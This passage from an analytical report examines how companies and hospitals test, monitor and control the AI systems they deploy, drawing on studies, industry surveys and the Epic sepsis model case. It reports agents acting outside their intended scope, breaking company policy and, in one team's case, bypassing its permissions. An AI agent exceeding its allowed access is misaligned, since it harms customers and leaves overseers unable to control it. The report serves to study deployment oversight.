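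There is little evidence that deployers use such tools. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no fixed set of test cases, so they would have had nothing to run in a program like Inspect. They relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between live versions. Some companies avoid outside software for building agents because their security rules forbid certain external libraries, and the same rules could also block free testing tools.

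A developer's main published document is the system card, a report on a model's tests, known weaknesses and safeguards. Deployment guides are more practical. Partnership on AI expects developers' documents to cover appropriate uses, limitations, ways to reduce risk and safe building practices. EU law now requires developers to give some information to the companies that build on their models. A document might warn that a model tends to agree with the user. An insurer using the model would then have to work out that a customer who insists a burst pipe was "sudden" could get its assistant to confirm cover, and write a test for that. It is unknown how many deployers read these documents closely enough to do this.

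Information is also lost at every step down the chain. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) began with about 2,700 modified versions of four small open-weight models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. After filtering, its researchers had a language model check the documentation of about 1,300 of them for information on the task, training method, training data and safety. They favoured well-documented versions for their sample, but some of those still had no safety notes. Organisations that reuse such models have to decide whether to deploy, block or repair them without a full account of how they were made.

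### Terms of use

A developer's terms of use list what customers may not do with its models, and the developer enforces them on deployers and their users. OpenAI's system relies on an identifier for each end user. OpenAI may block an identifier whose requests look like risky work in biology or chemistry, and as of June 2026 it could not unblock individual identifiers. It expects the deployer to stop blocked people from opening new accounts and warns that the whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations.

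So even enforcement creates work for the deployer. An insurer whose customers log in with a policy number can keep a blocked person out fairly easily, but this would be harder for a shop with a public chatbot. If OpenAI wrongly blocked the policyholder with the garage full of pesticides, the insurer would need to serve that person another way, perhaps permanently.

Developers' terms of use mostly guard against misuse, while most of the insurer's likely failures are honest mistakes. Some developers also require a person to review decisions in fields such as insurance, but they can't easily see whether anyone does. Partnership on AI recommends that developers regularly publish figures on violations, which would help outsiders judge how well enforcement works.

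### People

Developers place engineers with some customers, and consulting firms train their own staff to set up the models. This is the only channel that could pass on skill directly. An engineer who spends a month with an insurer's claims handlers can show them how to read a transcript and settle an argument over a test case. The insurer has to free up the handlers' time and keep someone who can carry on when the engineer leaves.

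There aren't enough engineers for this to reach most deployers. Giving each of Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers one engineer for three months would take nearly 3,000 years of work. A 200-person insurer is unlikely to be among the first customers to get an engineer.

A deployer that hires a contractor will get its help from the contractor, and the quality of that help varies. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed used no automated tests and instead adjusted its agent by hand for each client in response to feedback. Developers also place engineers with large customers, but there is little public evidence on whether these engineers teach anyone to test and monitor the product or mostly get it running.

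### Notices of incidents and model changes

Partnership on AI asks developers to tell their partners about significant incidents, though it says good practice in incident reporting is still emerging. Notices of model changes are more routine. OpenAI publishes its *Changelog* and keeps a separate page of planned retirements.

The changes come quickly. OpenAI scheduled 17 model versions to shut off on 23 October 2026, along with the fine-tuned models that customers had built on them, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions leave OpenAI's API on 14 January 2027, and GPT-5.1 follows on 1 April, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) and *The Next OpenAI API Shutoff* (2026). One version of GPT-4.1 mini has the date 14 April 2025 in its identifier, so it will have lasted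 21 months.

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model. If an assistant uses three models that each last 21 months and retire at different times, its owner has to replace one about every seven months.

Each change can break something because, as Pan and colleagues found, a team's prompts and tests become fitted to one model's behaviour. Suppose the old model promised cover too readily, and the contractor added three stern instructions against it. A successor that follows instructions more literally might send every customer to a handler. A test script that looks for the words "not covered" will also miss a reply where the new model uses "excluded" instead. Anyone who fine-tuned the old model also has to fine-tune the new one and then test its refusals again.

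The insurer may not get the notice, since the developer deals with the contractor that holds the account. Digital Matters warns website owners that a plug-in may be running on GPT-4o mini without their knowledge. The simplest remedy is a contract clause requiring the contractor to name the model, pass on retirement dates and allow time for a retest. One advantage of forced updates is that careless deployers also get the developer's newer protections.

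### Open-weight models

A deployer can avoid forced model retirements by downloading an open-weight model and running it itself. Cost also pushes companies towards open-weight models. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that model costs cut the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, from about 50% to minus 50% by June 2026. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

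Two committees of the US House of Representatives have investigated this trend. Their report found that startups and Fortune 500 companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, effective and easy to customise, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees' Republican chairmen are mainly worried about national security. But much of what the committees found about makers losing contact with their models' users would be true of open-weight models from any country.

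Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash has a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, offers reassurance that Airbnb is not Alibaba's customer and that Chinese companies have no access to its data, according to Bloomberg's *Airbnb’s Chesky Says US is ‘Misunderstanding’ Use of Chinese AI* (2026). He may well be right about the data, but a company without a commercial agreement also has no supplier obliged to warn it about problems or fix them. The table compares what reaches a deployer in each case.

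| Channel | Model rented from its developer | Model that the deployer downloads and runs |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Trained refusals, plus the host's classifiers and checks | Trained refusals, which anyone with the weights can remove; the deployer must add its own classifier |
| Tools | Free testing software and downloadable classifiers | The same |
| Documents | System card and deployment guides | The maker's model card, often with little about later modifications |
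| Terms of use | The developer can block a user or close the account | A licence, which usually only the rights holder can enforce |
| People | Engineers or consulting partners, mostly for large customers | Usually nobody from the maker |
| Notices | Public change log and retirement dates | No direct notice, since the maker may not know who has a copy; the old version keeps working |

Less reaches deployers when a modified model passes through several companies. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, built its Composer 2 model on a Moonshot model, which became public only when an independent developer identified the original. Safeguards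 can also be lost along the way, and the committee estimates that stripping them from one recent Chinese model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. The committees want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would at least let an insurer that bought the product see which models it contains.

Open weights also give a skilled deployer more control. Williams and colleagues suggest that a developer with a model's weights may be better placed to find and reduce the risks of its own changes than one that fine-tunes through another developer's service. DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company approved and deployed 25 model families. It could drop most of them almost immediately, but it expects replacing one model in a larger system to take six months. The insurer in the example has no such engineers.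 Partnership on AI leaves filters and ongoing evaluation for a particular use to the companies that adapt open models and build applications on them, so the insurer would need to find a contractor that does both.

### How far can protection at the source replace skill?

The developer's protections would probably catch none of the insurer's worst failures. A general safety classifier is unlikely to flag a wrongful refusal or a false promise of cover, because both read like ordinary, polite messages about insurance. If the assistant shows one customer another's records, it is because the insurer's own systems let it open the wrong file.

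But the insurer's list of failures is short partly because the developer has already dealt with many others, such as help with weapons, sexual images of children and instructions for self-harm. Failures like these look much the same in every customer's product, so the developer's safeguards can replace nearly all the skill a deployer would otherwise need to prevent them, provided that nobody has fine-tuned those safeguards away.

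Specialist suppliers can cover failures that are common to one industry but not to all users. *FinGuard* (2026) describes a classifier, built on a model with 8 billion parameters, that looks for breaches of financial rules. It scored 88.8 out of 100 at detecting violations of consumer rights, against 81.4 for a general model about fifty times larger, and 89.4 against 80.7 on money laundering. On general safety tests, however, it scored 81.0 for judging users' requests, while the best general classifier in the comparison scored 86.8, so a bank would want to run both. One supplier can serve many firms this way because financial regulations are the same for every firm in a market. The approach doesn't suit rules specific to one firm, such as the flood clause in one insurer's 2019 contracts.

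The best argument for leaving safety to the developers is that better models also make fewer local mistakes. A stronger model that has the full contract in front of it should misread fewer clauses, and two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed said standard models already met their needs. Fewer mistakes matter a great deal to policyholders but do less to reduce the insurer's testing, because rarer failures take more cases to measure. A better model also can't settle questions that the insurer's own handlers disagree on.

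Default protection could cover more of the work than it does now. A software firm could sell an assistant that logs every conversation from the first day, sends each apparent exclusion to a handler, keeps the same model version until somebody approves a change or the developer retires it, and has an off switch that the head of claims can use. None of this requires knowledge of the insurer's contracts, so the firm could build it once for all its customers, much as makers of ordinary software install security updates automatically.

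Such defaults have weaknesses. A manager who finds the handlers' queue too long can switch off the approval step, and a firm may believe it is monitoring because it keeps full logs, even if nobody reads them. The defaults would still change the skills the insurer needs. Its staff would have to decide what the right answer is, how many errors to accept and when to stop the service. Claims handlers and their managers already make similar decisions about human work, but very few know how to build a logging system or test a model's refusals.

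## What do deployers do about safety now?

The most careful studies of how organisations test and monitor their AI are small. They mostly cover people who build products on somebody else's model, and rarely the organisations that buy those products. Industry surveys reach more deployers, but the companies that pay for them usually sell a remedy for the problem being surveyed.

### High awareness and patchy practice

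*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 developers who build software on ready-made models and a questionnaire completed by 86 others. The researchers compared the answers with 874 failures in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm or near-harm from AI systems. They recruited interviewees by writing to 667 Hugging Face users, 13 of whom took part, and added five developers from their own contacts. They then dropped two interviews that yielded little. They also excluded 44 questionnaire respondents for lack of experience, doubtful answers or inattention, leaving the 86.

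These developers knew what could go wrong, but their safety practices were uneven. Thirteen of the 16 interviewees brought up harmful, biased or inappropriate output, and the questionnaire respondents rated all eight kinds of failure at least 4.2 out of 5 for importance. Fourteen interviewees described testing for failures and ten described building a set of test cases, but only seven described monitoring the model's inputs and outputs. Only five looked into a model's known risks before using it, and three considered at the start what might be sensitive for the software's users.

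Testing also varied widely. The 14 include one interviewee who picked some questions at random and looked at whether the answers seemed safe, and another who scored the answers automatically and sent the low-scoring ones to a person. A third developer relied on the reputation of the model's maker, saying of Meta's models, "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side".

The weak start probably causes the most harm, because a team that hasn't listed possible failures can only test for the ones it happens to think of. One interviewee admitted to fixing the problems that showed up, which missed any that nobody had expected. A contractor who works this way for the insurer would test for rude replies and probably never think of wrongful refusals.

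The figure for monitoring is uncertain. It counts only the interviewees who mentioned monitoring, so it misses any who monitor but didn't bring it up. Even if the 16 interviewees had been a random sample, seven out of 16 would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 20% to 70%. The questionnaire doesn't provide a better estimate, because it included only practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which excluded monitoring. The nearest item was collecting users' feedback about failures. It had the lowest average of any practice, and 12.8% of respondents said they never did it. Gao and colleagues suggest that many developers regard it as somebody else's job.

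Developers also seem to overlook some risks that are common in the incident records. Half of the incidents involved an unreliable model, and 32% involved harmful or biased output, both of which developers worry about. But 31% involved irresponsible or unintended use, which only six interviewees raised, and 28% involved malicious use, which five raised. (An incident can fall into several categories.) In one case, an employer's automated system dismissed staff without a human check. Questionnaire respondents rated irresponsible use lowest of the eight, though it still scored 4.21 out of 5.

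Some of this mismatch comes from the database, which depends on news coverage. The press is more likely to report that a company let software sack people than that an assistant misread a flood clause, which usually goes unreported. Leaks of private data make up only 2% of the incidents, although half of the interviewees worried about them, and leaks are probably more common than that. A fifth of the incidents also involved safety-critical systems, such as self-driving cars, which only two of the 16 interviewees worked on. Still, misuse often begins after the developer has handed the product over, so a developer can reasonably think that the customer should deal with it. Gao and colleagues did not interview the customers.

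### Better organised, but short of training

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. The industry uses "responsible AI" to cover work on fairness, transparency, privacy and safety.

The review describes progress. In studies from before 2022, many developers had never tested a system for unfair treatment of different groups. Those who had were often reacting to a public scandal or had found the problem by chance. Studies since 2023 describe dedicated jobs, in-house testing procedures and free toolkits in regular use. Some companies now count good documentation towards employees' performance targets.

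The obstacles have changed less. More than 120 of the 161 studies found that even people assigned to this work often lacked the expertise or training for it. More than 120 also reported that companies gave it lower priority than building and launching products, and more than 100 found that the available guidelines and tools were too general to apply to a particular system. Start-ups faced greater obstacles than large technology companies because they rarely had a team for the work and were often struggling to survive.

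Safety tools can do harm when people use them without training. Deng and colleagues describe a study in which many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what each one measured, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair. An insurer could do the same with developers' free testing software and get good scores without knowing whether any of them are relevant to wrongful refusals.

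The evidence of progress is weaker than the number of studies suggests. Most of the comparisons are between one group of people in 2019 or 2020 and a different group several years later. One researcher used a better design and interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously, though this is still only their perception. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys, three observed people at work and only two ran controlled experiments. These studies therefore describe well what people find difficult, but they can rarely show whether a training course or toolkit made a product fail less often.

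Few of the studies concern generative models like the one behind the insurer's assistant, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues think it is unclear how far the older findings carry over.

### Is a supervised agent a sign of weakness?

The largest study of agents in use, by Pan and colleagues, found that most operate under close human supervision. Between April and November 2025, the team collected 306 responses from people who build agents and kept the 86 whose systems were in production or a pilot. Respondents could skip questions. Of the 60 who said how many steps their agent can take before a person steps in, 68% put the limit at ten or fewer, and 47% put it below five. Of the 31 who described how they check the agent's work, 74% said that people check it, and 52% used a language model as a grader. Respondents could name several methods, so human checking was the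 most common method but not necessarily the main one for every agent.

Of the 20 teams the researchers interviewed, 16 had fixed the order of tasks in advance. Six let their agent read information but not change it, and three made it work in an isolated copy of the real system. Only one team let an agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with strict automatic checks. Only five teams had a fixed set of test cases. One of them had written the cases from scratch with experts, and the other four had assembled them from existing material such as logs and support tickets.

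Pan and colleagues argue that these teams deliberately gave up some capability to get more control, and did not simply lack the skill to build anything more ambitious. The arithmetic supports their argument. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it completes five steps without a mistake about 95% of the time, ten steps 90% of the time and fifty steps only 60%. A person who steps in after the fifth step can catch an error before the agent builds on it. The researchers also began with teams at major technology companies that do their own AI research, which presumably had the talent to build more complex agents. Experimental agents in the same survey ran for more steps than deployed ones, which suggests that teams tighten the limits when they release agents to real users. Teams also limited steps for speed, since every extra step keeps the user waiting.

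But the interviews also contain evidence of weakness. Seven of the 20 teams relied on expert review because their test cases covered too little, and they were still building better ones. Since these teams could not say how often their agent was wrong, expert review was sensible, and safer than combining a weak test set with full autonomy. But it doesn't tell a team whether next year's model is better or worse, and it depends on how many errors the reviewers catch, which the study doesn't measure.

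The limits also protect against some failures much better than others. Teams told the researchers that they put quality ahead of security and relied on designs such as read-only access to keep their systems secure. But 69% of the surveyed systems retrieve confidential or sensitive data, and a read-only assistant can still show one policyholder another's medical history. One team gave its agent the same permissions as the employee using it, and found that the agent could bypass them when tools or documents had conflicting settings.

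Keeping agents on a short lead therefore seems to be mostly a good safety practice that deployers worked out for themselves, and partly a substitute for evaluation they haven't managed to do. The study can't show how much the practice helps, because it covers agents that reached users and has no matched group of agents that failed. Respondents came through a Berkeley conference, an online course, developer meetups and social media, so they are probably more skilled than most deployers. Pan and colleagues warn against treating their figures as industry-wide estimates, and are working on direct audits of deployed systems.

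It is uncertain whether the supervision will last. Business Standard's *Businesses put up guard rails in deploying AI, prioritise governance* (2026) reported in September that firms were limiting agents' autonomy because they feared rogue agents. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) describes a similar shift between two surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat. Among respondents whose organisations run autonomous agents, the share that let agents change live systems without human review, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

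Companies rarely rewrite their release rules in four weeks, so part of that swing probably comes from differences in who answered. Each month's respondents were a separate, self-selected group of readers and panel members, and August had only 140. Plumb points out that the figure also fell among final purchasing decision-makers, from 88% to 61%, so a change in the mix of jobs is less likely to explain the drop.

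A much larger survey seems to show the opposite, but its results are compatible with careful supervision of newer agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports on a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne of 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Across five categories of AI, more than half said that their systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. But the categories include predictive analytics and robotic process automation, which companies have long let run unattended. Requiring a person to approve each answer does little if that person doesn't read it, and 45% of respondents believed their people use AI output without checking that it is accurate or suitable.

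### How often do agents go wrong?

Surveys from 2026 give very different answers, and most of their sponsors sell security or AI management products. Rubrik, a data security company, supported the survey by Economist Enterprise (2026). Cequence Security, which sells protection for software and agents, commissioned the survey described in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026). Dataiku, which sells a platform for building and managing AI, paid the Harris Poll for the survey reported in The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026). VentureBeat sells no such products, but it surveys its own audience.

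| Sponsor | Reported by | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrik | Economist Enterprise | More than 800 business decision-makers | A disruptive incident related to an agent | 98% |
| Cequence Security | Mascellino | 202 technology and security leaders | An agent acting outside its intended scope | 65%; with measurable impact, 29% |
| VentureBeat | Plumb | Those among 140 respondents whose organisations test before release | A system that passed internal tests, then failed with customers within the past year | 61% |
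| Dataiku | The News International | 685 chief information officers in eight countries | An agent breaking company policy in a way that affected the business or customers | 31%; in the UK, 53% |

The percentages differ largely because the survey questions differ. A "disruptive" incident could be a serious data leak or an agent that froze. Acting out of scope may mean opening a file that the agent didn't need. When questions cover only events with actual consequences, the results are closer, at 29% for Cequence and 31% for Dataiku. About three in ten is probably the best available figure for large companies that already run agents, although two sponsored surveys are weak evidence.

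Counting organisations rather than agents also makes the problem look worse. Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each has an independent 2% chance of going out of scope in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. If all companies were like this, nearly two-thirds would have an incident that year, even though about 98% of agents stayed in scope. None of the four figures in the table gives incidents per agent or per thousand tasks, which a deployer would need to compare its record with others'.

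VentureBeat's 61% is also unsurprising, because passing tests doesn't rule out rare failures, and a busy system will probably fail some customer within a year. A deployer that reports no such failure may have an excellent system or may not be checking for failures.

The surveys could also understate the problem, because a company can report only the incidents it noticed, and 47% of respondents in the Cequence survey lacked a reliable list of their agents. Companies that start monitoring properly will find more incidents, so they will look worse in a survey than companies that don't.

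*Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) and The News International both reported the British result in headlines about UK firms, but the survey asked chief information officers. The headlines can't be right, because most UK firms don't use AI at all. An earlier Dataiku poll of 600 chief information officers included 75 from Britain, according to IT Brief UK, and all worked at companies with revenue above about $500 million. If the newer poll had a similar number of British respondents, its 53% would mean about 40 people, with a margin of error of around 11 percentage points.

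Even so, 53% is well above the worldwide 31%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. British companies may be less cautious. IT Brief UK reports that 43% of British data leaders had delayed or blocked an agent in the past year, compared with 58% in the US and 59% across France and Germany. British officers may also be more willing to admit problems, and the polls don't provide a way to tell the two explanations apart.

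### Who can stop an agent, and who is watching?

The surveys agree more closely on whether deployers can intervene. In the Cequence survey, 32.2% said they could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. In a survey by Salt Security, another security company, 17.5% could interrupt agents automatically and 12.5% fully tracked what their agents did (Radar Digital, *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says*, 2026). Milburn's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control* (2026) reports that 23% of British chief information officers believe they can manage all their agents in real time. All three sponsors benefit from a low number, but they asked different people different questions, and in each survey only a minority reported this kind of control.

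How much this matters depends on how fast the agent can do damage. At 10,000 conversations a month, the insurer's assistant handles about 14 an hour. If a fault affects one conversation in ten and takes four hours to contain, it reaches five or six customers, so a person with an off switch is enough. An agent stuck in a loop, sending thousands of requests a minute to an internal system, needs an automatic cut-off. Most companies in these surveys are large and would have both kinds of agent. Figures on how many companies have written incident-response plans, or have rehearsed them, are harder to find than figures on stopping agents.

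Deployers can also be confident without good reason. In the Cequence survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% said they grant each agent the minimum access its task requires. Just over 46% could not easily produce a complete record of an agent's actions over the previous 30 days. The survey's author, Christopher Steffen, described a gap "between what's written down and what's enforced", which fits paper adoption.

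The largest survey of technical staff found a similar gap. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes answers from 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Splunk, a Cisco-owned maker of monitoring software, sponsored the survey. Eighty-five percent of respondents thought it important to see when a model invents an answer, but only 58% said they could reliably catch it. The 58% is probably an overestimate, since a team can't know about the invented answers it misses.

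Part of the trouble is that often nobody is in charge of monitoring AI. *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (Palmer, 2026) reports from the same survey that 38% of respondents' organisations had no clear owner for this work, and that 42% said their main difficulty in monitoring AI was that another team was responsible for it. These are IT departments with staff whose whole job is to monitor computer systems. At an insurer with five IT staff, a compliance officer and a contractor, it would be even easier for everyone to assume that somebody else reads the logs. Naming an owner costs nothing and requires no knowledge of AI.

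### The smaller firms that few surveys reach

Most of these figures describe large companies, but most deployers are small firms, which are less likely to use AI but far more numerous. The Office for National Statistics found in June 2026 that 28% of UK businesses with fewer than ten employees used some form of AI, against 49% of those with 250 or more. Among businesses with at least ten employees, the share had risen from about 12% in September 2023 to 35%. In the US, 33.9% of finance and insurance businesses used AI in early May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all businesses, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*.

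These statistics are more trustworthy than the industry surveys because government statisticians try to represent all businesses and aren't selling anything. For its *AI Adoption Research*, the UK government had interviewers question 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025 and weighted the answers by size and sector. Technopolis Group, which ran the survey with IFF Research, reports that 16% used AI and 80% neither used it nor planned to. A year later, IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) put the share using AI at 54%, based on a survey by the British Chambers of Commerce and the technology company Atos. Adoption rose quickly over that year, but official figures show a smaller increase. A chamber of commerce reaches particular kinds of firms, and firms that use AI have more reason to answer questions about it.

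Official surveys also miss some AI use. The UK government's interviewers asked for the person responsible for technology, so they could not learn about "shadow AI", which is staff using AI tools without their employer's knowledge. This is common enough to matter. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Vanson Bourne, "I do upload our business and company information to my AI app", while acknowledging the security risk. An employer can't test or monitor a tool it doesn't know about, and a ban may only make staff less open about using it.

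More importantly for safety, the headline figures from these official surveys show how many firms use AI, but not how many test it, monitor it or could switch it off. The industry surveys cover control, but mostly at companies with specialist IT and security staff. Even among those companies, size seems to matter. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 90% of companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion wanted a better approach to approving, monitoring and controlling AI, compared with 70% of larger ones. If that trend holds for smaller firms, a 200-person insurer is probably in a weaker position than any company in the survey, though a small firm with one simple assistant also has much less to control.

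The University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) concludes that scale drives AI adoption more than productivity does, and warns that AI may be widening the gap between large and small businesses. In a December 2025 survey of euro-area firms, described in Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026), about 80% underestimated how many firms of the same size, sector and country used AI, by 18 percentage points on average. A firm that can't tell whether its competitors use AI is unlikely to know whether they test it.

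## How well do hospitals test the AI they buy?

There is better data on US hospitals than on any other group of AI deployers. The American Hospital Association's national survey of hospital technology, which the federal government partly funds, asked in 2023 and 2024 whether hospitals test the AI they use. Most of the answers concern predictive models, not foundation models. A predictive model turns a patient's records into a risk score, such as the chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Testing one is easier than testing the insurer's claims assistant, because the output is a number and the hospital usually learns within days whether the patient fell ill. The survey results therefore indicate how much testing deployers do when it is fairly easy and mistakes can be fatal.

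### How many hospitals test their models?

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compares answers from 2,425 hospitals in 2023 and 2,080 in 2024. The share using predictive models linked to their electronic records system rose from 66% to 71%. Among the hospitals using these models in 2024, 82% had tested at least some of them for accuracy on local data, and 74% had tested at least some for bias, such as more false alarms for patients of one race than another. After introducing the models, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some of them.

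The first two of those figures had barely changed since 2023, but hospitals were testing more of their models. The share that tested all or most of them rose from 63% to 71% for accuracy and from 44% to 57% for bias. The share that monitored all or most of their models was 58% in 2024, the first year the association asked about monitoring.

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025), using the same 2023 survey, reported that 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. These figures are lower than Chang and colleagues' 80% and 73% for testing at least some models, almost certainly because Nong's team counted only hospitals that tested all or most of their models. On that stricter count, Chang and colleagues get 63% and 44%, and Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, get 62.6%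 and 45%. The small remaining differences probably come from how each team weighted the answers and handled missing ones. The University of Minnesota's announcement that fewer than half of hospitals had checked for bias, in McDill (2025), *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy*, is therefore true only if we count just the hospitals that checked all or most of their models.

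Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 46.7% of hospitals using AI models in 2024 tested most or all of their models for accuracy and bias and also monitored them. Another 32.6% did none of these things for most of their models.

### Which hospitals test less?

Independent hospitals are much less likely to use predictive models than members of hospital groups, and those that do use them test them less. Hospitals that buy their records system from the leading supplier are also well ahead of other hospitals. The table gives the 2024 figures from Chang and colleagues, again counting only hospitals that checked all or most of their models.

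| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Of users: tests for accuracy | Of users: tests for bias | Of users: monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hospital group | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Customer of the leading records supplier | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Customer of another supplier | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
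| Under 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |

Accuracy testing varies more with group membership than with hospital size. The largest hospitals lead the smallest by nine percentage points, while group members lead independent hospitals by 35, up from 22 a year earlier. Over that year, the rate rose from 66% to 76% among group members and fell from 44% to 41% among independent hospitals, though that fall is small enough to be chance.

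Independent hospitals and hospitals that belong to a group are about equally likely to use predictive models without having tested most of them for accuracy. About 22% of all independent hospitals do so (59% of the 37% that use predictive models), compared with about 21% of group members. The independent share isn't higher because so few independent hospitals use these models at all. The problem will grow if they buy more models before they learn to test them.

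Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins, and those that had developed their own models, were more likely to report local testing. In-house development is probably more a sign of skill than a cause of testing, since a hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one. The news site Healthcare Dive reports from the same study that hospitals were most likely to test if they used models to predict risks for inpatients, and less likely if they used them for outpatient follow-up or billing.

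Nong's team suggests several reasons hospitals skip testing AI, including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial reward, and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. In a survey of 182 hospital leaders by the market research firm Black Book Research, the median small hospital gave 2.3% of its IT quality or safety budget to AI governance, compared with 6.8% in large health systems (Advisory Board, 2025). At that rate, a small hospital with a $500,000 IT quality or safety budget would have $11,500 a year for AI governance, enough for a few weeks of a statistician's time.

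### The Epic sepsis model

Doctors already accept that a treatment should pass a trial before they use it widely, though they often fail to follow the resulting guidelines. The best-known argument for testing predictive models in a similar way involves Epic Systems, the leading US supplier of records systems. In 2018 Epic released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hundreds of hospitals switched it on.

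Epic reported that the model had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, where it scored 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which patients had sepsis, or 67%, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, published by NHLBI, the US agency that funded the research. It also raised an alert in 18% of all stays, or about 6,900. Roughly 840 of those involved sepsis, so staff would have to examine eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

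The two results differ mainly because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of the illness to when a clinician acted on it, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said "we know that clinicians miss sepsis", and a model trained this way learns to miss the same cases. The researchers used a definition closer to the government's and ignored scores that came after treatment had begun, since an alert is little use to a doctor who has already ordered the drugs. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports Singh saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Still, a hospital that read only Epic's figure would have expected a much better alarm than it got.

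A hospital can't simply rely on Michigan's result either. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined outside tests of Epic's models. The sepsis model averaged 0.65 across eleven sites, but in one study of nine hospitals in the same network, it ranged from 0.54, hardly better than a coin toss, to 0.72.

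Some of Epic's other figures were much closer to the results of outside tests. Its model for predicting when a patient's condition will worsen averaged 0.79 in outside tests, close to the 0.80 Epic reported, while its model for end-of-life care averaged 0.76, compared with Epic's 0.89. Buyers couldn't have told from the documentation which figure was reliable.

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on about 227,000 patient visits at four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at every site. But the scores it gave patients meant different things at different sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37.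 If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have caught fewer cases, with no visible sign of a problem.

False alarms remained common. With each site's alert set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. All four health systems had fine-tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study didn't measure how well it works as delivered. In August 2025, Epic said that 731 hospitals used the new version and that more than 100 organisations still ran the old one.

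### What the IT chief's answer leaves out

The association asks the person who knows most about a hospital's technology, usually the chief information officer, what share of its models somebody has evaluated "using data from your hospital or health system". A test at the largest hospital in a group would therefore count for all the others, even though the sepsis model's results varied widely within one network. If a group's head office also fills in the form for every member, one person's opinion counts many times. That might explain why for-profit hospitals give such uniform answers on accuracy (83%), bias (83%) and monitoring (81%).

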